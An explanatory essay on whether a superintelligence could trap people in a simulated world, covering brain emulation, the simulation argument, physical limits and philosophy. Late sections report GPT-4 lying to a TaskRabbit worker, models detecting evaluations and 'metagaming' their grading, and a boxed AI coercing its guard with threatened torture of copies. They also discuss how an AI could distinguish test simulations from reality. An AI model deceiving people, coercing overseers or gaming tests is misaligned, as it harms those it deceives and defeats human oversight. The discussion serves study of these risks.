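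Zanichelli and colleagues think that electrodes could never cover a whole human brain, because the tissue could not tolerate so many implants. A captor might avoid that problem by connecting only to the nerves that carry sensations into the brain and commands out of it. It would also have to stop the commands from reaching the muscles, as the brain does during dreams. Otherwise a captive who ran in the simulation would move his real legs too. The simulation would also have to run in real time, because nobody can pause a living brain while a slow computer catches up.

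### Copying a brain

To copy a particular person, someone would have to map the wiring of her brain, work out how its neurons behave and run the result on a computer. Zanichelli and colleagues call the copy an emulation if it works for the same internal reasons as the original. They contrast it with a language model trained on her diary, which would probably make something up if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out. The emulation would either remember the event or report that it didn't.

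The mapping destroys the brain. Technicians fix the tissue with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice under an electron microscope. The person is dead before the copy runs. So anyone who fears that a machine will put them into such a simulation must either think the copy would be them or care what happens to it for some other reason.

The largest piece of human brain that researchers have imaged finely enough to map its wiring is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. AI has helped cut the cost of reconstructing a neuron from about $16,500 in the first project, on a worm, to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 each, reconstructing the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. A wiring map also doesn't show how each neuron behaves. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that nobody will ever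 be able to record every neuron in a living human brain, so researchers would have to infer the behaviour from structure.

Computers can already simulate networks with about as many neurons as a human brain. A team led by Lu simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,012 graphics chips, running 65 to 119 times slower than real time. The team estimated the connections from brain scans that can't show single neurons, so the network did not copy any particular person's brain. The Allen Institute, one of whose scientists worked on the report, says in *How far are we from a human brain simulation* that emulating a human brain is probably a few decades away. A superintelligence might do it sooner. It also would not need to run the simulation in real time, because a simulated mind would slow down along with its simulated world and would not notice.

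Bostrom assumes that a program reproducing a brain in fine enough detail, perhaps down to individual synapses, would be conscious. Many philosophers accept this, though not all. If the assumption is wrong, the copied brains would not be conscious, so no one would be held captive in the simulation.

### Eight billion people, two ways

For simulated surroundings, the machine has to supply everyone's senses:

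8 × 10⁹ people × 10⁸ bits a second = 8 × 10¹⁷ bits a second

For simulated minds, it has to run everyone's brain. Bostrom gives estimates from 10¹⁴ operations a second, based on what it takes to imitate part of the retina, to 10¹⁷, based on the number of synapses and how often they fire. Taking 10¹⁶:

8 × 10⁹ people × 10¹⁶ operations a second = 8 × 10²⁵ operations a second

These totals are in different units, so comparing them depends on how many operations a computer needs to work out each bit of scenery. If it needed 1,000, the false world would take 8 × 10²⁰ operations a second, or 8% of the 10²² that Bara gives for all the world's AI chips. If it needed a million, the false world would take 80 times the chips' capacity. Running the minds would take 8,000 times the chips' capacity in either case.

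Bostrom writes in *Why Make a Matrix?* (2005) that simulating brains would be more efficient than keeping real ones in pods, but with present hardware it would use far more power. If simulating a brain takes 10¹⁶ operations a second, each one would need ten Nvidia H100 chips drawing 7,000 watts, while a living person needs about 97 watts from food. For eight billion people, the chips would draw 56 trillion watts, about 16 times the electricity the world generates.

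Bostrom considers much more powerful computers. One, designed by the engineer Eric Drexler, would be the size of a sugar cube, not counting its power supply and cooling, and would perform 10²¹ operations a second, enough to simulate 100,000 brains. Bostrom also cites a rough estimate that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform 10⁴² operations a second, enough to simulate 12 quadrillion times today's population.

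He then estimates what it would take to simulate the mental life of everyone who has ever lived. He assumes 100 billion people, 50 years each and 30 million seconds in a year:

10¹¹ × 50 × 3 × 10⁷ = 1.5 × 10²⁰ seconds of human life

At 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second, the total is 1.5 × 10³⁴ to 1.5 × 10³⁷ operations. Bostrom's paper gives 10³³ to 10³⁶, which is about 15 times too low. The error barely affects his argument. He says the planet-sized computer could do the whole computation using less than a millionth of its power for one second, and the corrected figures raise that to at most 15 millionths.

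Uncertainty about how much computing power a brain simulation needs matters much more. Zanichelli and colleagues note that a 2008 study estimated that simulating one brain would take between 10¹⁵ and 10³⁰ operations a second. They add that the right figure is unsettled because nobody knows how much biological detail a faithful copy needs. At 10³⁰, the planet-sized computer would take nearly five years to simulate all human history. A civilisation that owned one could still do this, but at that rate a machine with today's chips could not simulate a single person.

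### What the inhabitants would notice

Bostrom argues that a simulator can leave out details nobody is observing, such as the atoms in the walls. It can omit the fine structure of the Earth's interior and simulate little more of distant galaxies than a telescope would show. If someone puts a leaf under a microscope, the computer can generate the cells at that moment.

Bostrom makes an exception for devices that depend on unseen detail and give results people can check, above all computers. If a simulated student asks a laptop for the factors of a large number, she can check the answer by multiplying them, so the simulation has to find the real factors. Bostrom thinks the simulator might have to represent computers down to their individual logic elements. This would add little to the computing needed for simulated minds, since all the world's AI chips perform about 10²² operations a second,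 roughly 0.01% of what simulating the eight billion brains would take. If the prisoners were instead real people in pods, and the scenery took 1,000 operations per bit, simulating their AI chips would take about 12 times as much computing as the scenery. The captor might reduce the computing needed by setting the false world in 1999, as the machines in the film do.

Mistakes would still happen, but Bostrom says that if people's minds were simulated, the director could edit the memory of anyone who noticed one, or go back a few seconds and rerun the simulation differently. It could also read people's intentions and fill in a leaf's microscopic detail before anyone examined it. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (2025), he adds that our own brains do something similar when they keep us from realising that we are dreaming, however strange the dream.

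A captor with people in pods couldn't correct mistakes so easily. It could change the false street, but the woman who saw it flicker would still have a memory of it in her physical brain. Erasing that memory would mean finding and reversing changes in a vast number of synapses. It could instead drug her, distract her or persuade her that she was tired. *The Matrix* gets this about right, since people in the film notice when the machines alter something, and experience it as déjà vu.

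### The limits of physics

The astrophysicist Franco Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, argues that physics rules out a simulation of our world by anyone in a universe like ours. He starts from the principle that information is physical. Erasing one bit in a device at absolute temperature *T* releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. He also uses the holographic principle, which limits how much information a region of space can contain according to the area of its surface. He then works out what three simulations would need just to store their starting state:

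| What the computer simulates | Information (bits) | Energy (joules) | Roughly equal to |
|---|---|---|---|
| The visible universe in full detail | 3.5 × 10¹²⁴ | 8.9 × 10¹⁰¹ | 3 × 10³⁰ times all the energy in the visible universe |
| The Earth in full detail | 9.8 × 10⁷⁴ | 3 × 10⁵² | Every star in a globular cluster, converted to energy |
| The Earth in coarser detail | 1.7 × 10⁵¹ | 4.3 × 10²⁸ | The Sun's output for two minutes |

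A very advanced civilisation could perhaps run the coarser simulation of Earth. Vazza based its level of detail on neutrinos, particles that can pass straight through the planet. A detector at the South Pole has recorded some so energetic that their wavelength is about 10⁻²³ metres. Vazza reasons that the simulation must be at least that fine all the way through the Earth, or the neutrinos would behave differently from the ones physicists observe.

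He then asks how fast such a simulation could run. Light crosses 10⁻²³ metres in about 4 × 10⁻³² seconds, so the computer would have to update the whole planet more than 10³¹ times to advance it by one second. Even a black hole, which in theory is the fastest possible computer, could perform only about 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second on each bit. One second on the simulated Earth would take between 1.3 million and 100 million years. (The paper prints 14 million for the lower figure, but its own result of 4.2 × 10¹³ seconds is 1.3 million years.)

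These calculations don't apply to a simulation that computes only what its observers perceive. Physicists infer from detector records that neutrinos pass through the Earth's core, and a simulator could produce those records without computing the core. Bostrom makes this reply in his FAQ, as do Edge and Brown (2026) in a published commentary on Vazza's paper.

Vazza anticipates part of the reply, accepting that his limits would not rule out a hallucination produced for one mind. But he says that a world shared by many people needs a consistent model, and that once people do experiments, the model quickly grows into a planet simulated down to very small scales. In *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, an article they published about their commentary, Edge and Brown object that he asserts this growth without showing it. Vazza stood by his result on Mastodon in April 2026,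 joking that each side could forever tell the other it had missed the point.

Edge and Brown are right about the gap in the argument. To keep people's experiences consistent, a simulator has to keep a record of what it has shown them, which grows with the number of observations, not the number of atoms. Storing everything that eight billion people see, hear and feel for 80 years, at 10⁸ bits a second each, would take about 2 × 10²⁷ bits. Vazza's coarser simulation of Earth needs nearly a trillion trillion times as much. Consistency also takes computation, because one chemist's results have to fit what another finds ten years later, and nobody has calculated how much. But Vazza's paper doesn't show that it would require simulating the inside of the planet.

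His assumption that the simulator obeys our physics is better supported. Supporters of Bostrom's argument can say that the world simulating ours may have different laws, but a superintelligence that people built here and that later put them in pods would have to work with the laws we know.

*Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025) raises a more abstract objection. It argues that reality contains truths no algorithm can derive and that a simulated universe is therefore "logically impossible". *Provability vs. Execution* (2025) replies that this would follow only if nature performed computations that no ordinary computer can, and nobody has found a physical process that does. Even if the objection were right, it would rule out a complete copy of the universe, and imprisoning people in a simulation would require much less.

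### Why a machine would go to the trouble

A machine might hold people in a simulation to pacify, study or threaten them. Simulation would be an odd choice if the machine only wanted to pacify them, because permanent anaesthesia would also prevent rebellion, without a false world or a connection to the optic nerves. The machine could also kill its captives, or scan their brains and store the copies without running them.

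A machine would have reason to put people in a false world only if it needed them to be conscious and to go on living something like a life. For example, its makers might have told it to keep human beings alive and content, and defined a human being as something with a human body. The machine might conclude that people would be safest in pods. It would then have a reason to run a simulation to keep them content, and the definition would give it a reason to keep their bodies rather than run their minds as software.

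A machine could also deceive people without simulating their entire world. People learn most of what they know about the world beyond their neighborhood through screens. A machine that controlled the networks could invent a war, an election or a plague while people went on living in their real houses. They could still travel and compare notes, so this deception would be easier to expose than a full simulation. But it would require no surgery, and a machine could begin it long before it had conquered anyone.

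Study is a better reason for a full simulation. In *Why Make a Matrix?*, Bostrom suggests that future historians might want to see how their own past unfolded or how it could have gone differently. Perhaps Napoleon conquered Europe in their world, and they built ours to find out what would have happened if he had lost. Simulated minds would suit this purpose better than captives, because a researcher could run the same century a thousand times and change one thing each time. The researcher would also have a reason to hide the simulation from the people in it, who might behave differently if they knew. But if a machine only wanted to predict what people would do, it might not need to make the simulated people conscious, just as a weather model can predict rain without producing any.

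Bostrom also mentions art and tourism. These are motives of people, or of machines with tastes like people's, and nothing about superintelligence implies them.

### A threat from inside the box

A machine might not have to run a simulation to threaten someone with one. In a 2010 post on the forum LessWrong, "The AI in a box boxes you", the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong imagined a superintelligent AI that its makers keep on an isolated computer. It asks its guard, Dave, to let it out. It says that if he refuses, it will create several million perfect, conscious copies of him and torture each for a thousand subjective years. It adds that it will put every copy in exactly the situation Dave was in five minutes ago and torture only the copies that refuse to release it, and then asks how certain he is that he is outside the box.

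If the AI has made a million copies of Dave and each has the same experiences as he does, only one of the 1,000,001 people having this conversation is the real guard. Dave has no evidence that he is that one. So he seems to face almost certain torture if he refuses, and if he is a copy, agreeing would not release the AI.

Suppose Dave thinks the chance that he is a copy is *q*. If he is a copy and refuses, he suffers a loss of *T*. If he is real and lets the AI out, the world suffers a loss of *L*. He does better to refuse if

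(1 − *q*) × *L* > *q* × *T*

With a million copies, *q* is 0.999999, and *L* would have to be at least a million times as bad as *T* to justify refusing.

One common reply is that Dave shouldn't believe the AI. It would need a detailed copy of his brain, which it could hardly get by talking to him. Running a million copies at normal speed, at 10¹⁶ operations a second each, would also take 10²² operations a second, as much as all the world's AI chips can perform. If Dave thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that the copies exist, on the usual reckoning *q* is at most one in 1,000, however many copies the AI claims to have made. Refusing is then better as long as *L* is more than about a thousandth of *T*. Some philosophers instead give more weight to possibilities that contain more observers. On their view, the threat gets stronger as the AI claims more copies, which many people take as a reason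 to doubt the view.

Another reply is that if Dave never gives in to threats, his copies will all refuse too, because they think exactly as he does. An AI that knew this would gain nothing by making the threat, and would have little reason to spend computing power on carrying it out. This reply works best if Dave committed to the policy beforehand and the AI can see that he did. It fails against an AI that wants to frighten the next guard, or that enjoys cruelty.

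Dave can also reason that an AI willing to torture millions of people is too dangerous to release. If he is real, he can switch it off, which would also end any simulated copies of him. The AI's makers could ensure that no single guard can open the box.

Armstrong's AI only has to make Dave believe that he might be in a simulation. To put a copy of Dave in his position, it would have to simulate only five minutes of one man's experience of a room, rather than a planet or a lifetime. Carrying out the torture would take vastly more computing, but the threat can work without it. This way of gaining power over people would take a weak machine far less computing than anything in *The Matrix*, and a guard who had never thought about it might give in.

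### The simulation argument

Many people have heard that philosophers have shown we probably live in a simulation. Bostrom's 2003 argument has a weaker conclusion, that at least one of three things is true:

1. Almost no civilisations at our stage survive to become "posthuman", meaning that they have most of the technology that physics allows.
2. Almost no posthuman civilisations run many simulations of their ancestors.
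3. Almost everyone with experiences like ours is in a simulation.

Suppose *f* is the fraction of civilisations that become posthuman, *g* is the fraction of those that are interested in simulating their ancestors, and *N* is the average number of simulations that each interested civilisation runs. Each simulation contains about as many people as one original history. The fraction of people like us who are simulated is then

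*f* × *g* × *N* / (*f* × *g* × *N* + 1)

If 1% of civilisations become posthuman (*f*), 1% of those are interested in running simulations (*g*) and each interested civilisation runs a million (*N*), then *fgN* is 100 and about 99% of people like us are simulated. If only one posthuman civilisation in a billion is interested, the fraction falls to about 0.001%. Since a planet-sized computer could run an enormous number of simulations, the fraction is close to 1 unless *f* or *g* is close to zero.

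Bostrom adds a principle of indifference to get from that fraction to a belief about ourselves. If 99% of people with experiences like yours are simulated, and you can't tell from your experiences which group you are in, you should be 99% confident that you are simulated. He compares this to a harmless gene that 99% of the population carries. If you haven't been tested for it, you should be 99% confident that you have it.

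The argument doesn't show which of the three is true. In 2003 Bostrom thought it sensible to divide one's confidence roughly evenly between them, and in 2005 he called a probability of about 20% for the third quite reasonable. He now declines to give a number and says only that the probability is substantial. He has noticed that people who accept the argument often find it obvious which of the three is true, but they disagree about which.

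Even if the third were true, we would not be captives like the people in *The Matrix*. We would be simulated minds with no bodies in pods, and nobody would have captured us. The simulators in the argument are a civilisation's descendants who are curious about their past, and no machine has to have conquered anyone. Nor does the argument make it more likely that a superintelligence will put people in pods in the future, which depends on the machine's goals and what it can build. Bostrom also distinguishes his argument from Descartes's demon. Descartes asked how we could rule the demon out, whereas Bostrom starts by trusting science and asks what our best theories imply about future computers.

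Simulated people would still be subject to someone's unchecked will, which is how Pettit defines domination. The simulators could watch everything these people do, suspend the laws of nature or end the world, and the people inside would have no say. By Pettit's definition, the simulators would dominate them even without ever interfering.

Bostrom compares the simulators to gods because they made the world we see, are more intelligent than us, and are nearly all-powerful and all-knowing within our world. They might also reward or punish people after death by running them again somewhere else. A lifelong atheist once told him that this was the best argument for God's existence he had ever heard, and immediately became an agnostic. But Bostrom's simulators are more like the gods of myth than the perfectly good God whom Luck discusses. They are physical beings with limited computing power, and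 the argument gives no reason to think they are kind.

Anyone who runs a simulation also has reason to suspect that they live in one. Bostrom speculates that this might make simulators treat the people they simulate well, in case their own simulators are watching and will judge them by it.

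## Whether people inside could tell, and what they would have lost

In the *Meditations* (1641), Descartes looks for something he cannot doubt by supposing that an evil demon produces everything he sees and hears, so that the sky, the earth and his own hands might be illusions. No experience could rule this out, not even the pain of pinching himself to check that he was awake, because the demon could have produced that too.

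The demon might even interfere with Descartes's reasoning, so that he went wrong whenever he added two and three. Descartes decides that he can at least be sure he exists, since the demon can't deceive someone who isn't there. To justify believing in the rest of the world, he argues that God exists and is too good to let him be so thoroughly deceived. Readers who reject his proofs of God need another reason to believe the world is real.

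An illusion created by a computer would be no easier to detect than one created by the demon. Barry O'Sullivan, an AI researcher at University College Cork, told the Irish broadcaster RTÉ that he didn't think our world was a simulation, "but I'm not sure how I'd possibly know if it was".

Many philosophers reply that knowledge doesn't require certainty. A woman can know that her keys are on the kitchen table even though she can't rule out that a demon is deceiving her. This reply is good if the deception is merely possible, weaker if it is fairly likely, and weaker still if someone really has put her in a pod.

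### The digital spoon

The philosopher David Chalmers agrees that we can't rule out living in a simulation, but he denies that most of our beliefs would then be false. He made the case in "The Matrix as Metaphysics" (2003) and in his book *Reality+* (2022). He restates Descartes's argument for virtual worlds roughly as follows:

1. We don't know that we are not in a virtual world.
2. Nothing in a virtual world is real.
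3. So we don't know that anything is real.

Chalmers accepts the first premise and rejects the second. When physicists found that a table is mostly empty space, they concluded that they had learned what tables are made of, not that there were no tables. He thinks we should react the same way if we found out that tables are made of bits in a computer. In *The Matrix*, a boy who bends a spoon with his mind explains that there is no spoon. Chalmers says the boy should have explained that the spoon exists and is digital.

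Chalmers's view depends partly on how words get their meanings. A woman who has spent her whole life in a simulation learned the word "tree" from digital trees. When she says there is a tree outside her window, she means a digital tree, and there is one. *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously* (2024) describes the hypothesis as roughly a combination of two older ideas, that someone created the world and that computation underlies physics. Someone could believe both and still be right about everyday things, such as where she parked her car.

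The philosopher Terry Horgan disagrees. In *The Simulation Hypothesis*, Chalmers answers that Horgan relies on the intuition that a brain kept in a vat and fed false signals is mostly wrong about its world. Many people share that intuition, but it may come from imagining that we were taken from our homes and put in the vat. Chalmers agrees that a recent captive would be wrong about a great deal. In his 2003 paper, he imagines a man who was kidnapped and connected to a simulation yesterday, and now believes he is in a casino in Las Vegas. The man's words still refer to the world he grew up in, where he is lying in a laboratory.

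If Chalmers is right, a superintelligence that put living people into pods would deceive the first generation about almost everything around them. A man who thought he was sitting in his old kitchen would be wrong, because that kitchen would be somewhere else. His great-grandchildren, born in the pods, would be right about their kitchens, because they would always have used the word to mean the simulated kind. Much of the deception would therefore fade over a few generations without the machine changing anything. But the great-grandchildren would still be wrong about how they came to be there if the machine had taught them a false history.

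### Pandora's box

In *Illusory world skepticism* (2024), the philosopher Susan Schneider argues that this answer to Descartes is too comfortable. She imagines a superintelligent AI called Pandora that builds a simulated world to deceive the people in it. Pandora gives it laws of nature quite unlike those of her own world, along with a fake history and an invented religion. She fills its internet with AIs that spread disinformation.

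Schneider accepts that the objects in Pandora's world are real, but she says that the world is still an illusion. "Real" can mean that something exists, or that it is what it appears to be. A forged banknote exists as a piece of paper, but it is not what it appears to be. In Schneider's terms, a world is illusory if its architect deliberately sets out to deceive its inhabitants on a large scale. Simulations need not be illusory. Climate scientists, for example, simplify the weather to predict it, not to mislead anyone.

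Chalmers replied in the same issue of the journal that intending to deceive people doesn't mean succeeding. If Pandora wants the inhabitants to be wrong about whether they own tables, she will fail, because they do own tables. Her invented laws don't make their physics false either. When physicists in the box work out how fast apples fall, they learn a law of their own world. They don't know the laws of Pandora's world, but they would be wrong about them only if they believed their own laws applied there too.

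Chalmers agrees, however, that Pandora could deceive people about their history by forging documents and spreading lies, as human propagandists do. He therefore accepts that a world could be partly illusory but doubts that it could be wholly so. Schneider doesn't make clear which she means.

Chalmers seems to be right that people in a simulation could have true beliefs about ordinary objects such as tables. But they could have those beliefs and still be wrong about who rules them, whether there was a war, and whether they can leave. A captor would need to deceive them only about these three things.

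### From a simulation to a deceiver

Schneider also argues that we should take seriously the possibility that we live in such a world ourselves. Her reasoning has four steps:

1. If the simulation argument is correct, we are probably in a simulation.
2. The architect of a simulation as large as ours would probably be a superintelligent AI.
3. Such an AI might well be deceptive.
4. So there is a serious possibility that our world is a deliberate deception.

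The first step goes further than Bostrom's argument, which doesn't show that we are probably simulated. Schneider acknowledges that she is assuming this step.

For the second step, Schneider draws on astrobiology. Steven Dick, a historian at NASA, estimated that intelligent life elsewhere could be between 1.7 and 8 billion years old. Dick and others think that a civilisation able to send radio signals may have only a few hundred years before it merges with its machines or they replace it. Software can be copied and backed up, and it can run in places that would kill an animal. Schneider concludes that the most advanced civilisations are probably made up of AIs, and that these would be the most able to simulate a world. She admits that she is generalising from a single case, our own, but replies that it is the only one we have.

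Chalmers finds an AI architect quite plausible. But the argument gets weaker the more seriously we take Pandora. Dick's estimate describes the universe we observe, while our simulators would live in the universe outside it. If Pandora invented our laws and our history, she could have invented our stars as well, and we could learn nothing from their ages about where she comes from. According to Chalmers, Peter Godfrey-Smith, another contributor to the journal's discussion, makes a similar objection to the simulation hypothesis in general, arguing that anyone who seriously suspects it should also doubt the background knowledge that led to the suspicion. Chalmers answers that a faithful simulation would leave most of that knowledge intact. This doesn't help Schneider, because a deceptive simulation would not be faithful.

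She also argues that simulating our world would take a quantum computer, since an ordinary one would need resources that grow exponentially with the size of the system. She treats such a computer as a form of superintelligence. But a computer can run an enormous simulation without being an agent, as weather-forecasting computers do. And a simulation that left out whatever nobody was observing might not need a quantum computer.

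The evidence for the third step comes from present AI. In one test Schneider describes, the language model GPT-4 hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it said it was a person with poor eyesight. In another experiment, AI agents playing hide-and-seek hoarded objects to keep them from the other team. Chalmers replies that an AI able to simulate a universe would be far more advanced than these systems, and that its makers might have fixed such faults. He adds, in Schneider's favour, that our world contains a lot of bias and misinformation.

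GPT-4 told a one-sentence lie to get past an obstacle, which shows that AI systems can deceive people when it helps them complete a task. Building an entire world to deceive its inhabitants is a much larger project, and the lie isn't evidence that an AI would attempt it. Such a world has no obvious use, and Pandora has a motive to build one only because Schneider gives her one.

Schneider considers the objection that a deceiver would have simulated simple laws to save itself trouble, whereas ours involve all the complications of quantum mechanics. She replies that the deceiver may have chosen complicated laws to fool us. That is possible, but if a deceiver could have chosen any laws, simple or complicated, the laws we find are no evidence that one exists.

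She says only that the chance of an illusory world "may not even reach ten percent", which already assumes the conclusion of the simulation argument. She doesn't derive the number, but it would be 10% if, for example, AIs ran four out of five simulations and one in eight of those AIs was a deceiver. With Bostrom's 2005 figure of about 20% for our being simulated, the overall chance would be 2%. Someone who thought deceivers were much rarer would get a far smaller number.

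### A world that stops at the city limits

A captor could save effort by making the false world small, but the captives might then find its edge. Eric Schwitzgebel imagines a simulation of one city. Everyone in it exists, but anyone who looks past the edge sees a kind of false screen. People who leave the city disappear, then return with false memories of having been elsewhere. All the news from abroad is invented.

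Chalmers doubts that such a world would stay small. Suppose he remembers a long video call from New York with Schwitzgebel, who was in California. If only New York exists, something still had to produce Schwitzgebel's half of the conversation, and a crude imitation would be easy to detect. A convincing one would have to talk about its own friends, and because they might call New York the next day, the simulator would soon be imitating much of the Earth.

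Chalmers considers that the simulator might use something like a language model to play the people outside the city. These characters might not be conscious, in which case the New Yorkers would be right about their streets but wrong to believe that their cousins elsewhere had minds. He thinks it is far from clear that anything could behave so convincingly like a person without being conscious.

Chalmers also gives a numerical reason to expect a large world. Suppose tiny simulations, each containing one person for a few minutes, outnumber simulations of the whole Earth by a million to one. If each large simulation contains a billion people, people in large simulations still outnumber those in tiny ones by a thousand to one. A simulated person should therefore expect to be in a large one. He is tentative about this, and allows at least a one in ten chance that the world is small if it is simulated.

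We can learn little from the calculation about a machine that holds people captive on purpose. Such a machine would make the world as large as it needed to keep them from noticing. It could keep that world small by putting them in a medieval village, where nobody has a telephone and few people travel more than a day's walk.

### Looking for a grid

Some physicists have looked for signs of a simulation in nature. In *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation*, Beane, Davoudi and Savage (2012) asked what we would notice if someone had simulated our whole universe on a grid of points. They based the idea on simulations that physicists already use to calculate the force that holds an atomic nucleus together. These simulations replace continuous space with a grid and compute what happens at each point, but they cover a region only a few times wider than a proton.

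The main sign of a simulation run on a grid of points would be that some directions in space differed from others. On a chessboard, a piece that moves one square at a time along rows and columns takes 7 moves to travel the length of one side and 14 to reach the opposite corner, although the straight line to that corner is only about 1.4 times as long as the side. Particles moving across the grid would similarly behave differently along its axes and along its diagonals.

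A particle's wavelength shrinks as its energy grows, so a very fine grid would noticeably affect only the most energetic particles. The best candidates for showing this effect are cosmic rays, particles that reach Earth from space. A single proton can arrive with 5 × 10¹⁹ electronvolts, about as much energy as a tennis ball thrown at 60 km/h. Protons above roughly that energy lose some of it by colliding with the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang, so physicists expect few of them to reach us.

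A grid would also limit the energy a particle could have, and a coarser grid would set a lower limit. Since cosmic rays reach about 10²⁰ electronvolts, any grid must have a spacing of about 10⁻²⁷ metres or less, a trillionth of the width of a proton. If the spacing were close to that maximum, the directions of the most energetic cosmic rays would form a pattern with the symmetry of a cube. If it were much smaller, the collisions would stop the protons first, and the grid would stay hidden. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible signs of alien technology, still lists this pattern as something astronomers could look for.

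Beane and his colleagues also considered the muon, a heavier relative of the electron. In 2012 its measured magnetism differed slightly from the predicted value, and a grid could in principle have explained the gap. But a grid that coarse would have limited cosmic rays to energies nearly 3,000 times lower than the cosmic-ray limit allows. In 2025 physicists used their own grid simulations to revise the prediction, and most of the gap disappeared.

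The test depends on the simulator using a fairly crude method. Physicists can already correct for many of the errors that a grid introduces, and Beane and colleagues think only the very earliest simulations of a universe would be likely to leave these errors in. But they point out that a simulator with finite resources must use a grid spacing larger than zero, so discovery always remains possible in principle. A cubic pattern in the sky might only show that space itself is a grid, which doesn't require anyone to have built it.

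### Why a careful captor could pass any test

A test can change our minds only if we would expect a different result in a simulated world than in an unsimulated one. In terms of odds,

odds after the test = odds before × P(result if simulated) / P(result if not simulated)

Suppose we start with a 20% chance that we are simulated, and that 5% of simulators would be careless enough to leave a visible pattern in the cosmic rays. If astronomers search thoroughly and find nothing, the chance that we are simulated falls only to about 19.2%. A simulator that computes only what people observe doesn't need a grid, so the search could not detect it.

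Even if a test exposed the simulation, a captor that can edit records could erase the evidence. For people in pods, a cosmic-ray detector would be part of the simulation, and the machine would choose its readings. If the machine made a mistake on Monday, it could correct the data on Tuesday, along with every backup and printed copy. Someone who had written the original figure in a notebook would find the corrected figure there instead.

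She might still remember the original figure, unless the machine had erased that memory too. But her memory would contradict a notebook, a database and all her colleagues, so it wouldn't persuade many people, and it might not persuade her. If one person in a billion noticed a real fault each year, that would be eight people in a world of eight billion. Their reports would be lost among those of the many more people who misremember things or see things that aren't there.

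Chalmers treats interference with memory or reasoning as a separate problem from simulation, because a captor could do it to people in the ordinary world too. He thinks doubts about such interference are particularly hard to answer. Anyone who suspects that something has altered her reasoning can check it only with that same reasoning. Simulation matters here mainly because code may be easier to alter than brains.

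In *The Matrix*, Neo suspects that something is wrong, but he learns the truth because people outside contact him and disconnect him from his pod. Nobody in the film escapes by doing physics. Outside help may be the most realistic way out, although Neo can't be sure that the world he wakes up in isn't another simulation.

### AI systems that recognise a test

AI developers already put models in false situations to find out how they behave, inventing companies, inboxes and emergencies for them. Models increasingly recognise these as tests. In October 2025, Nolan reported in Fortune (*‘I think you’re testing me’*) that Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 often understood when someone was testing it, and that it told the researchers, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening."

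The trend has continued. OpenAI reported in the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published with its newest models in November, that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing about evaluations than GPT-6 Astra, which it had released in September. Mowshowitz (2026), who reviews the report in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, concludes that unless OpenAI changes course, it is safe to assume that future versions will always know when they are in a test.

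OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a related behavior called metagaming, in which a model reasons about how people will grade, reward or monitor it instead of only doing the task. OpenAI took the word from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge from outside the game to decide what a character does. The company measures only the metagaming that a model writes down in its reasoning, so it could miss metagaming that a model does silently.

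These results are less encouraging for human captives than they look. A model has learned from a vast amount of writing about the outside world, including real emails and probably papers on how researchers test AI, so it can notice when a test inbox is too tidy. Someone born in a simulation would have no knowledge of an outside world to compare it with. We also can't judge a model's accuracy from signs of suspicion, because a model that always suspected a test would catch every test but be wrong about every real task.

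### The cleverer side

Some AI researchers hope to control a superintelligence by training it in one simulation after another, until it could never be sure it had reached the real world. It might then behave well in case its makers were still watching. In *What if we make it think it’s in a simulation?*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this would fail because a smart enough AI would be able to tell the difference.

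They give several signs the AI could use to tell whether its world is real. The real world is large and detailed enough to explain how the AI came to exist, and it contains far more computing power than the AI needs to run. Its laws are simple and leave no gaps, whereas a video game is a set of special rules with a character added. The AI could also run experiments, such as making a brilliant stock trade and studying the billion human-level trades that might follow over the next day. Its makers could invent a billion trades, but they couldn't work out how a real market would respond to a move they didn't understand.

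Our own world has most of these features. Evolution explains how we came to exist, the laws of physics appear simple, and there is plenty of matter that could be turned into computers. We therefore have good reason to think we don't live in a false world built by beings no cleverer than ourselves. But a superintelligence could easily provide fossils and simple laws, and it could fake the consequences of any trade a human could make, however subtle.

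A chess master can usually tell when a beginner is pretending to be a master, but a beginner can't tell whether her online opponent is another beginner or a master playing badly on purpose. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a superintelligence could be in a similar position to the beginner, and might wonder whether far more advanced beings were simulating it. They doubt that it would have any reason to think those beings cared how it treated people, but they don't suggest that it could rule out being simulated.

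Even a superintelligent machine would have limited computing power, however. Captives might try to overload it by giving their computers many problems whose answers they could check, such as factoring large numbers. But the machine could slow simulated minds down along with their world, and if it held people in pods, it could make their computers break down. So people are most likely to discover a simulation if the machine is careless or doesn't mind their knowing.

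### Nozick's tank

If people never found out, it isn't obvious what they would have lost. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an experience machine that could give you any experience you wanted. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, believing you were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick asked whether you would plug in for life. He thought most of us wouldn't, and concluded that something matters to us besides how our lives feel from the inside.

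Nozick suggested that we want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. University of Notre Dame's *The Experience Machine* compares this to solving a puzzle in a dream and waking to find it unsolved. We also want to be a certain kind of person, and someone floating in a tank is neither brave nor kind. Nozick then imagined other machines to meet these wishes. *The Experience Machine* describes a "transformation machine" that turns you into the sort of person you want to be, and a "result machine" that produces any result in the world that you would have produced. He thought people would still hold back, perhaps because they want to live their own lives "in contact with reality".

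People in a simulation like the one in *The Matrix* would lose less than people in Nozick's tank. Nozick's novelist hasn't written anything, because technicians supplied the experience of writing. A novelist in the Matrix chooses her own words, and other captives can read the book and dislike it. She can also act bravely or be kind to real people. Chalmers similarly distinguishes a simulation, in which people make choices, from a scripted film that someone lives through. He thinks life in a simulation can be roughly as good as life outside one.

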